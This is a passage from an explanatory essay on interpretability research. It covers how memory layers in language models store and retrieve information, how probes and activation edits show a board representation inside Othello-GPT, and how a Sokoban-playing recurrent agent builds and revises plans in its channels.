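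Today's language models mostly rely on attention, which uses a similar kind of content lookup. Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, describe attention as storing a key and a value for every past token, comparing the current query with all the keys, and returning a weighted sum of the values. Every token gets an entry, so a controller no longer chooses what to write. The computation grows with the square of the text's length, so other designs compress the past into a recurrent state of fixed size. Many language-model agents also keep memories as readable text outside the model.

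Zhao and Jones also use a table of slots, but their memory layer reads only a few of its 262,144 slots at a time. Each slot's address combines one of 512 first-half keys with one of 512 second-half keys, so the layer can find the eight best slots for a token by scoring 1,024 half-keys.

The network writes to these slots as it reads a text, while its ordinary weights stay fixed. If only one token in a stretch of text has used slot i, the update is

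V(i) ← V(i) + g s(i) (v − v̂)

Here V(i) is the vector in the slot, v̂ is what the layer retrieved, and v is the vector for the token that came next. The slot's share of the read is s(i), and g is a gate between 0 and 1. The update moves the slot towards a value that would have helped predict the next token.

### Tracing a passkey to its source

Because the writes are explicit, Zhao and Jones could trace a slot back to the tokens that last wrote to it. They hid five passkeys in a text of about 4,000 tokens, had a small language model read it four times, and asked for the six-digit number that belonged to the code 8320. The model correctly answered 964876. Two of its layers had this kind of memory, so it retrieved 16 slots for each digit. They counted a slot as a hit if it stored the correct next digit.

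| Digit produced | 9 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits among 16 slots | 7 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 12 | at least 10 |

At least 64 of the 96 retrieved slots were therefore hits. The first digit was the hardest, probably because all five passkeys followed similar words and the model had to pick the right one. Some misses came from other passkeys in the same text, and others from passkeys that weren't in the text, probably left over from earlier tests. Zhao and Jones describe the layers as distributed storage in which agreement among many slots makes up for errors in a few.

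A hit shows what last wrote to a slot, which isn't quite the same as what the slot contains. Suppose the gate is fully open and the eight slots have equal shares. Each slot then moves by an eighth of the error, and so does their combined output. After four readings with the same slots and shares, the layer would have closed only about 41 per cent of the gap, and the rest would be what the slots held before. Real shares are unequal, so the figure will vary, but a slot labelled "964876" may still contain a good deal of older material.

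The hits do not show that the slots produced the answer either, because the model may have been able to read the passkey directly. It also had attention layers that could look back 512 tokens, and the passkey was about 90 per cent of the way through the text, or roughly 420 tokens from the end.

The full set of 500 test texts, which had passkeys at random positions, provides better evidence. In some models, accuracy rose from below 10 per cent after one reading to above 70 per cent after several, and the models could still retrieve passkeys from texts of 128,000 tokens. When the researchers stopped the slots from updating in a separate test, the models became clearly worse at predicting long documents but were less affected on short ones. The models' behaviour therefore depends on writing to the memory, but these results don't show what any particular slot contributed.

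Other models in the same study did largely bypass their slots. The layer's output mixes the retrieved value with a value computed from the current token:

output = g v̂ + (1 − g)v

Here v is the current token's own value. When g is close to zero, the retrieved value hardly matters. In models whose attention could reach the whole text, the gates settled near zero and the memory barely improved predictions. When the researchers then limited attention to 512 tokens for most of the training, the gates opened more. In either case, a list of retrieved slots would have suggested that the model was using its memory, so an observer needs to record the gate's value as well.

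### A lookup table with predictable addresses

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, introduces Engram, a large memory table inside a language model. A fixed formula turns the last few tokens into row numbers, so the same phrase always leads to the same rows, and an observer can work out which rows the model will read without running it. Training sets the contents, so the table holds traces of the training text and nothing from the current conversation.

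Different phrases can share a row, and one phrase can have several meanings. Engram therefore has a gate that compares the retrieved vector with the model's current activations and suppresses the vector if the two don't fit. The text alone determines which rows the model will read, but not how much they will affect it, because the gate depends on what the model has computed so far.

Cheng and colleagues compared a model that had the table with one that had no table but the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation per token. The version with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 5 points higher on BBH, a test of reasoning. The researchers attribute the gains to the early layers no longer having to piece together common names and phrases, which leaves more of the network free for other work. The larger gain in reasoning would have been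 hard to predict from inspecting a table of short phrases. Because the two models were trained separately, the comparison doesn't show what the Engram model would lose if someone emptied certain rows of its table.

### Erasing and swapping slots

An experimenter has to change a slot to find out what it does, but this can easily go wrong. Suppose the experimenter erases row 1 of the three-row memory by setting it to (0, 0), and the head uses the same key with β = 5. If the program treats an empty row as having zero similarity, rows 1 and 2 now get about half the weighting each. The head returns (−0.01, 0.50), so the controller receives half of row 2 instead of a blank. If the network then makes a mistake, the cause could be the loss of row 1 or the unwanted input from row 2.

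Swapping two rows of memory affects a head that finds rows by location, but not one that looks them up by content, because that head finds the same vector in its new place. In the copying task, an experimenter could swap two rows from the middle of the sequence after the network has written them. The network should then output those two vectors in the opposite order. This experiment would directly test the program that Graves and colleagues inferred from their plots.

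To test what a slot contributes under content lookup, an experimenter must change what the slot returns without changing how the head finds it. For the key (1, 0), changing only row 1, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, −0.6), does this. The row's similarity to the key stays at 0.8, but the second number returned goes from 0.61 to −0.57.

Zhao and Jones's design would make such an experiment easier because it keeps keys and values separately. Their case study recorded the slots without altering them. An experimenter could leave the keys alone and replace the values that the model retrieves for 964876 with those for 831209, another passkey in the text. If the slots supply the answer, the model should give 831209. The passkeys would have to be more than 512 tokens from the end, so that attention couldn't read them directly.

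### A memory with labels

Some of these difficulties come from storing unlabelled vectors, and a memory could use labelled parts instead. Dorsey and Huggins (2026), in *The Dynamic Gist-Based Memory Model (DGMM)*, propose a graph in which every node and link has a type from a fixed list. In their example, Jack and Jill fetch fresh water. Separate nodes hold the people, the action and the water, and other nodes record when the event happened, when the system learned of it, and which book it came from. Stored experiences never change when the system adds a new one or recalls something.

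Dorsey and Huggins present the proposal as a theory of how to design a memory, not as a working system. The design would let an observer see what the system had stored and where each item came from without using a probe. But it deliberately separates storage from interpretation, so that the system can understand an old experience differently in a new context. Dorsey and Huggins write that "meaning is not stored in DGMM because it cannot be stored", and that the system produces it during recall. Someone reading the graph could find out who fetched the water and which book reported it. To find out what the system would conclude, they would also have to examine which parts of the graph it recalled and how it interpreted them.

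## The board position inside a network trained on Othello moves

Most networks have no labelled memory or separate table of slots, so researchers have to look for stored information among the ordinary activations. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this with a network they had trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network never received a picture of the board or the rules, and they wanted to know whether its activations still contained the current board position.

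In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and every trapped disc changes colour. A move can therefore change squares far from the square where the disc is placed. Anyone who has only the list of moves has to work through all of them to find the colour of each disc on the board.

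Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The top prediction of the random-games version was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the low error rate, because it was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers left out every training game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings.

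Unlike the recurrent networks in earlier sections, Othello-GPT has access to every earlier move each time it makes a prediction. It doesn't need to carry a fully computed board from one turn to the next, so any board in its activations may be one it has just computed from those moves.

### Reading the squares

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at one layer. They used linear probes and nonlinear probes with a hidden layer. The table gives the lowest error rate across the eight layers.

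| | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe recovered the board almost perfectly from the network trained on random games. But a probe this flexible might have computed the board itself from a record of the moves in the activations. The same probe did badly on the untrained network, whose activations also carry information about the moves. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it isn't conclusive, since an untrained network might scramble the moves in a way that makes them harder to use.

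The comparison with meaningless labels from the first section is a more direct check. Hewitt and Liang (2019) call it a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language network called ELMo. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real tags minus its score on the random ones.

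| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are practically tied on real tags, but the large nonlinear probe memorised random tags so well that its accuracy of 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

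This control does not transfer directly to Othello. Words recur constantly, but most full boards appear in very few games, so a probe could not memorise a random label for each board. The control has to use something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) made a similar choice of control for probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will work. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. The real probes still outscored it by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

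Control tasks can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a random task comes entirely from the probe, since activations that make words easy to identify also make it easier for the probe to memorise a random tag for each word.

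### Editing the board

An intervention gets round much of this problem, because a clever probe can't by itself change what the network does. Li and colleagues chose a square, such as one with a white disc on E6, and altered the activations until the probe reported a black disc there:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the network's activations at the latest move, L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α sets the size of each step. The probe stays fixed while the activations change. Making this change at the fourth layer and every later one gave the best results.

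If E6 turns black, the set of legal moves changes. For an edited board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's top N predictions and counted each illegal move they included and each legal move they left out. Over 1,000 test positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position. Without editing, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the same boards.

Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors was even lower, at 0.06 against 2.59. I find these the most convincing results in the study because the network can't have learned from its training games which moves are legal on such boards.

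In one example, researchers edited a disc at one layer, but the next layer changed it back, and the edit lasted only after they repeated it in later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) defends this procedure, which may look like cheating, by comparing the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, to scratch paper. Several layers write parts of the board there and several read it, so a researcher can read the board at one layer but may have to edit several to control the result. Editing a single layer had a smaller effect.

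### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was nonlinear "in an essential way", because linear probes did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels caused the poor results. They trained a linear probe to classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Accuracy at the best layer rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent on the same network.

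Suppose, for example, that a network keeps two activations for a disc. The first is +1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

| Disc | Current player | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 |

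A probe can read ownership by checking whether the first activation is positive, but to read colour it has to multiply the two activations, because the disc is black when their product is +1. No linear probe gets more than three of these four rows right, as with the bit split between two nodes. But a linear probe trained only on black's turns would read colour perfectly on those turns, since the second activation is the same in all of them.

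If the network stored the colour in the first activation instead, colour would be easy to read and ownership would be hard, although the two activations together would carry the same information as before. A probe can therefore fail because of how the researcher chose to describe the board.

The linear colour probe may have picked up very little about colour, which would explain its score of about 75 per cent. Averaged over a game, around half the squares are empty, so a probe that detected every empty square and assigned disc colours at random would be right about three-quarters of the time.

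In hindsight, it makes sense for this network to store ownership, because the rules are the same for both players and the network can then use the same calculation on every turn. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that retrieve information from earlier moves, attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

The new coordinates also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the current player's by adding a single vector, the probe's direction for "mine", to the activations at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11. Because the edit is a simple addition rather than the result of a long search through the activations, there is less reason to suspect that it works by exploiting an odd pattern.

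Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects. Newton's law of gravity uses the squared distance, so this might be the simplest quantity to store for a network that calculates gravity, even though it looks like a nonlinear representation of distance.

Later work supports the linear account. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) trained ownership probes on Othello-GPT and tested them on 58,000 positions, where they were 99.4 to 99.5 per cent accurate in the upper layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports earlier findings that even a transformer with one layer and one attention head develops a linear representation of the board, and that this representation becomes clearer in deeper networks.

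### Strong signals and important ones

A researcher who didn't know the game had a board would not know to train a probe on its squares. They could instead find the largest patterns in the activations and try to work out what they represent, as Jonas and Kording did with the processor. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) shows how this can go wrong.

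Researchers trained small networks to output two facts about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy fact was the value of one input, and the hard fact was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The networks learned to output both perfectly on new examples, and the two facts had equivalent roles, since each determined one output. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy fact explained over half of the variance in the activations, and the hard one explained only about 5 per cent. When the researchers plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy fact, with almost no trace of the hard one.

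One feature can vary more than another without being more useful. Suppose one activation is +3 or −3 depending on the easy fact, and another is +1 or −1 depending on the hard fact. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy fact accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance. But both facts are equally easy to recover from whether the activations are positive, so an output that depends only on that can use both equally well.

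One cause of the bias is that networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy one still dominated. Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or it can check whether either input is on alone. These methods produce different intermediate values, so the signal may be spread over patterns that a search for the final answer misses.

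A probe for a known feature can still detect a weak signal, so this bias doesn't undermine the Othello results. But because of the bias, the size of the board signal can't show how much of the network's computation depends on the board. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, accept activity as a representation if its content is both decodable and used by the network. Othello-GPT's board meets both conditions.

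### How the network gets from moves to a board

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. A programmer would probably write the first step as a loop that starts from the opening position and, for each move, places a disc and flips the trapped ones. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't run this loop in a single pass, because up to 60 sequential updates would need about 60 layers and Othello-GPT has eight.

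A square stays occupied once someone has played there, so the list of moves is enough to identify the empty squares without replaying the game. After the first layer's attention heads have gathered the earlier moves, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. The network needs more layers to work out the colours of the discs. Its activations also record which discs the latest move flipped, and Nanda and colleagues could change the predicted moves by subtracting that signal.

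The rest may depend on many local rules. An invented example is "If the current player owns B4 and D4, and the opponent has just played C4, treat C4 as the opponent's." Such a rule covers a few squares in one situation, and a network could combine thousands of them without representing the general rule for flipping. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 investigation that found evidence for such a "bag of heuristics" in Othello-GPT. The investigators could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looks for such rules by fitting decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to the activity of individual neurons.

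The network doesn't always seem to use the complete board to find legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. This was still true when they required only 90 per cent of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Late in a game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler calculation could be good enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network may calculate legal moves in two ways, or it may produce an early estimate and refine it using the board.

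### Testing the game as a whole

Each probe result concerns one position, and a network can do well on single positions without a coherent model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

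Their tests therefore compare longer continuations. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same board, as it should. If two lists lead to different boards, some continuation is legal on only one board, and the network should detect this difference. For this second test, recall is the share of real differences that the network detects, and precision is the share of detected differences that are real. Vafa and colleagues also made detours by replacing some of the network's moves with random legal ones, and counted how many games stayed legal to the end.

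| Othello-GPT trained on | Compression | Precision | Recall | Legal games, 1% detours | Legal games, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The network trained on random games, which the editing experiments used, passed almost perfectly. The network trained on championship games failed, even though a nonlinear probe could read more than 90 per cent of the board's squares correctly from it. Its low compression score may be partly unfair, because the network learned to predict experts' moves and the test treats any move it gives a probability below 1 per cent as disallowed. The detour results are harder to explain this way, because the network went on to make illegal moves.

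Transformers trained on New York taxi routes showed a similar problem. The next turn they predicted was almost always possible, and a probe could locate the taxi at least 91 per cent of the time, but their routes implied a map with impossible streets. Replacing 1 per cent of turns with random detours reduced the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent for the network trained on shortest paths.

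In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a trained network uses the board when it learns something new. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained copies of the network on 100 small sets of examples. If a network generalises by board, its copies should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should not consistently give the same answer for different boards. A perfect score on either test is 1. On the same-board test, a transformer already trained on Othello moves scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708. On the different-boards test, the trained transformer scored 0.624 and the untrained one 0.843.

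The networks seemed to group boards with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to output the board, the networks often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The same approach gave a starker result for a transformer that predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly. After further training to predict forces, its answers implied a different law of gravity for each sample of solar systems, and none of these laws was Newton's.

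These results are compatible with the editing experiments, because a network can use a board to choose moves and still not rely on it when it learns an unrelated task from 100 examples. The results also come from a different Othello transformer, whose top prediction was legal only about 90 per cent of the time. If a network represents a board square by square, its representations of two boards that differ in one disc will be nearly the same, so it will tend to give them the same label, which lowers its score. Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways too. However, Vafa and colleagues found that networks with better scores also learned sensible board tasks better, such as judging which colour had more discs.

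### Is the board a real internal model?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an analogy to defend the claim that the network represents the board. In the analogy, you are playing Othello while something outside calls out moves that are nearly always legal. You look outside and find two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches your game exactly. You would conclude that the caller was keeping track of the board and using it to choose its calls.

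Decoding the board position from the network's activations shows only that the information is present. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing the encoded position and checking whether the predicted moves change to fit the new board. Li and colleagues did this, and Nanda and colleagues did it with simpler edits. Together, their results are good evidence that the network trained on random games uses the board's content. A list of correlations between moves would not explain why the predictions fit boards that no game can reach.

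*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that Othello-GPT learned a hidden model of the rules as well as the board. The evidence for a model of the rules is weaker. Editing a disc changes the predicted moves as the rules require, but a large enough collection of local rules could produce the same changes. Defenders can reply that a model doesn't have to be compact to be real, and the near-perfect results on long continuations support them.

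How well the term "world model" fits Othello-GPT also depends on the definition. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) defines a world model as an internal state that changes roughly as the real situation does and from which the predictions follow. The edits support the second part of this definition, but the first is less clear because the network may recompute each board from the moves instead of updating the previous one. An experimenter could test this by editing the internal board at only one move and checking whether the change persists at the next.

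*Emergent World Beliefs* reports that linear probes also recover the pieces in chess networks, and that editing the networks' representations of those pieces shifts the predicted moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the Othello work to several other language models and also concludes that they learn the structure of the game. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains networks on several Othello-like games at once to study what happens when the same moves could belong to games with different rules. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess program Leela represents its best future moves in its activations, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

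## The plan inside a Sokoban-playing agent

The board inside Othello-GPT describes the current position. An agent can also store a plan for its future moves, so that it doesn't have to work out the same route at every step. Researchers have found stored plans in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, and have traced part of the calculation that builds them to individual weights.

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playing area.

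Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the agent, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An investigation of model-free planning*. They trained it with rewards alone, without giving it a model of how boxes move or a search procedure. They wanted a general network that could learn to plan through ordinary training.

### A memory shaped like the board

The agent's recurrent state is a stack of grids, called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The usual version has three layers with 32 channels each. A layer updates the number on a square by combining numbers from that square and its eight neighbours, using 3-by-3 tables of weights called kernels. The kernels are the same for every square. The three layers run in turn three times before each move, and each pass through all three is called a tick.

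Experimenters can hold the agent still for the first few steps of a level. These "thinking steps" give it more ticks but no new information, because the board doesn't change. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that six thinking steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent, and of hard levels from 42.8 to 49.7 per cent. Only the recurrent state changes during a thinking step, so the improvement must come from something that builds up in that state.

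The agent also pauses on its own. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that it often spends a few steps without making progress before it acts, and that its internal plan changes faster during those steps.

### Reading a plan from single squares

Planning would let an agent benefit from extra computation, but so could other processes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for the plan itself. They gave every square two labels: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The researchers could assign these labels only after a game had ended, because they depend on what the agent does later.

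They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the agent's state. The smallest probe reads the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and has only 160 weights. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the agent's input, which shows what is on each square.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting it. The table therefore uses the F1 score, which is 1 for a label only if the probe assigns that label to every square that has it and to no others. Each figure is the average over the five labels, at the layer where that average was highest.

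| | State, one square | Input, one square | State, 3-by-3 patch | Input, 3-by-3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next arrival | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

A linear probe that reads one square can't search for a route across the board, so it is unlikely to have computed the plan itself. That was a concern with the nonlinear Othello probes. Giving the probe a larger patch helped much more when it read the input than when it read the state. The plan for a square is therefore stored mostly at the matching position in the state.

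Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes with 10,240 weights to read a whole layer and predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only a little better than probes that read the input. The plan seems to be organised by place, with directions tied to squares on the board, so someone who had looked only for a list of moves might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

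### Watching the plan change

Bush and colleagues decoded the arrows after every tick and watched routes form. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until the two parts met. Several routes could grow at once.

Some early routes were bad. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from part of the level. A few ticks later, a longer route had replaced it. In other levels, the plan at first had two boxes going to the same target, and then one was redirected. Over the 15 ticks of five thinking steps, the decoded plan also became, on average, a better prediction of what the agent would do.

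The researchers chose many of these examples by hand, but they also ran a test that could have contradicted their interpretation. They built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor and another target at its entrance. A second box stands next to the entrance target, and pushing it straight ahead blocks the corridor permanently. If the plan grows backward from the far end, the agent should need more ticks to avoid this mistake when the corridor is longer. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten squares long, and three when it was 14.

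The agent doesn't always revise its plan when it should. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the agent formed a new route in the examples they show. But when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes kept the old one. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop searching.

### Overwriting the plan

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues changed it. A linear probe has a list of weights w(k) for each label k, and adding these to the state at a square makes the probe more likely to read that label there:

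g′(x,y) = g(x,y) + w(k)

Here g(x,y) is the list of 32 numbers at square (x,y) in one layer. The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the list for "never" to squares on the short route and the list for an arrow to the first square of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random lists of numbers of similar size.

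| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits often worked too, probably because "never" covers several squares of the short route and any disturbance there can spoil it. Their success varied widely from one random list to another. The 56.2 per cent for boxes in the first layer is therefore weaker evidence than it would seem without this control. The third-layer results are much harder to explain by disturbance alone.

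Another experiment used 200 levels like the ones with the corridor. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps and most of them with enough thinking steps. When the researchers wrote in an arrow that pointed into the corridor, or one that pushed the blocking box out of the way, the agent could solve levels it otherwise failed, even without thinking steps. The edit supplied a result that the agent would normally need extra ticks to compute.

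### From probes to single channels

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a DRC agent from a separate training run and found that they could read its plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many store one direction each. If a "push right" channel has a strong value at a square, the agent will push a box right from there.

The channels still took some decoding, because many are shifted by a square or two from the board and some mark a planned move with a negative number instead of a positive one. The researchers counted 20 channels for box movements, 10 for the agent's movements and 29 that combine several directions, and they call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, some mark targets or select the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

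To find out which channels matter as memory, the researchers erased only what each one carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute its value from the current board. Erasing the carried-over values in the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing them in the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for a random set of 37 path channels. This test is better than zeroing a channel completely, which would also remove what it computes from the current board.

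The ConvLSTM, like the LSTMs it is based on, carries forward a cell state and a hidden state. The cell state is designed to hold information for a long time, but the agent relied more on the hidden state for its memory. When the researchers replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every step, the solve rate fell by about 21 per cent. When they did the same to the hidden state, the agent could not solve any levels. Bush and colleagues had read and edited the plan in the cell state, which could still work because each layer computes its hidden state from its cell state.

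Taufeeque and colleagues then edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. Over 10,000 moves, this worked 86.3 per cent of the time with the box channels and 82.5 per cent with probes for box movements, which is a small difference given the margins of error. For the agent's own movements, the channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time and the probes only 20.7 per cent. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. (The agent's movement channels affect its behaviour only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.)

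### How a path grows

Because individual channels hold the plan, the kernels between them show how one part of the plan produces the next. Kernels applied to the image of the board first mark the ends of possible routes by putting values next to boxes and targets. Extension kernels then copy each value to the neighbouring square, forward along routes from boxes and backward along routes to targets.

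A grid with a single row is enough to show this. Suppose it has six squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, and let R(x) be the value of a "push right" channel at square x. An invented rule for updating it is

R(x) ← R(x−1) + 2R(x+1), limited to between −1 and 1

The first term extends a path forward and the second extends it backward. The picture of the board adds 1 at the box and at square 5, because pushing a box right from square 5 puts it on the target. A stopping signal keeps the target's square at 0.

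| Update | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first update, square 2 gets its value from square 1, and square 4 gets its value from square 5. In the second update, both parts reach square 3, which completes the path. Extending the path from the box alone would have taken four updates.

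The real network also has kernels for turns. If the box had to turn downward at square 4, the value at square 3 of the "push right" channel would feed square 4 of the "push down" channel. These turn kernels are weaker than the straight ones, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it.

### How a blocked path disappears

If the example instead has a wall on square 4 and no target, the wall's square takes the value −1 when the path reaches it and keeps that value. The toy rule gives double weight to the square ahead, so an obstacle ahead can outweigh the path behind.

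| Update | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 (wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fifth | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sixth | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The same kernels that built the path carry the negative value back along it. Once the value for "push right" is negative at the box, a route in another direction can replace that path.

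Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a 20-by-20 level, where a path growing back from the target ran into a wall. Negative values spread from the wall back to the last junction, and a path grew from there in another direction. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the bad path stayed and the plan ran through the wall.

They repeated the test on 512 levels, looking at moments when a plan value next to a negative square had fallen by more than half. Making the negative square positive prevented the fall in 85.1 per cent of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9 per cent in channels for moves coming up soon. Negative values in the channels for upcoming moves also help the agent choose between routes, which may explain the lower figure.

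### How competing paths are settled

Two good routes can start from the same box. The kernels between channels for different directions mostly have negative weights, so a strong value for one direction reduces the others at the same square. Suppose "right" starts at 0.6 and "down" at 0.5, and at each update each value doubles and then drops by the other's previous value, with the result limited to between 0 and 1. The values become 0.7 and 0.4, then 1 and 0.1, then 1 and 0. Without the subtraction, both would reach 1 and stay there.

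The same thing happened in the network when the researchers built a level with two equally good routes. The route with a slight lead soon suppressed the other, but both stayed active when the researchers set the kernels between the two routes' channels to zero.

This competition would cause trouble when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network avoids this by keeping the later push in a separate channel for distant moves, which doesn't take part in the competition. Once the agent has made the first push, its value disappears, and the later push can enter the channel for near-term moves.

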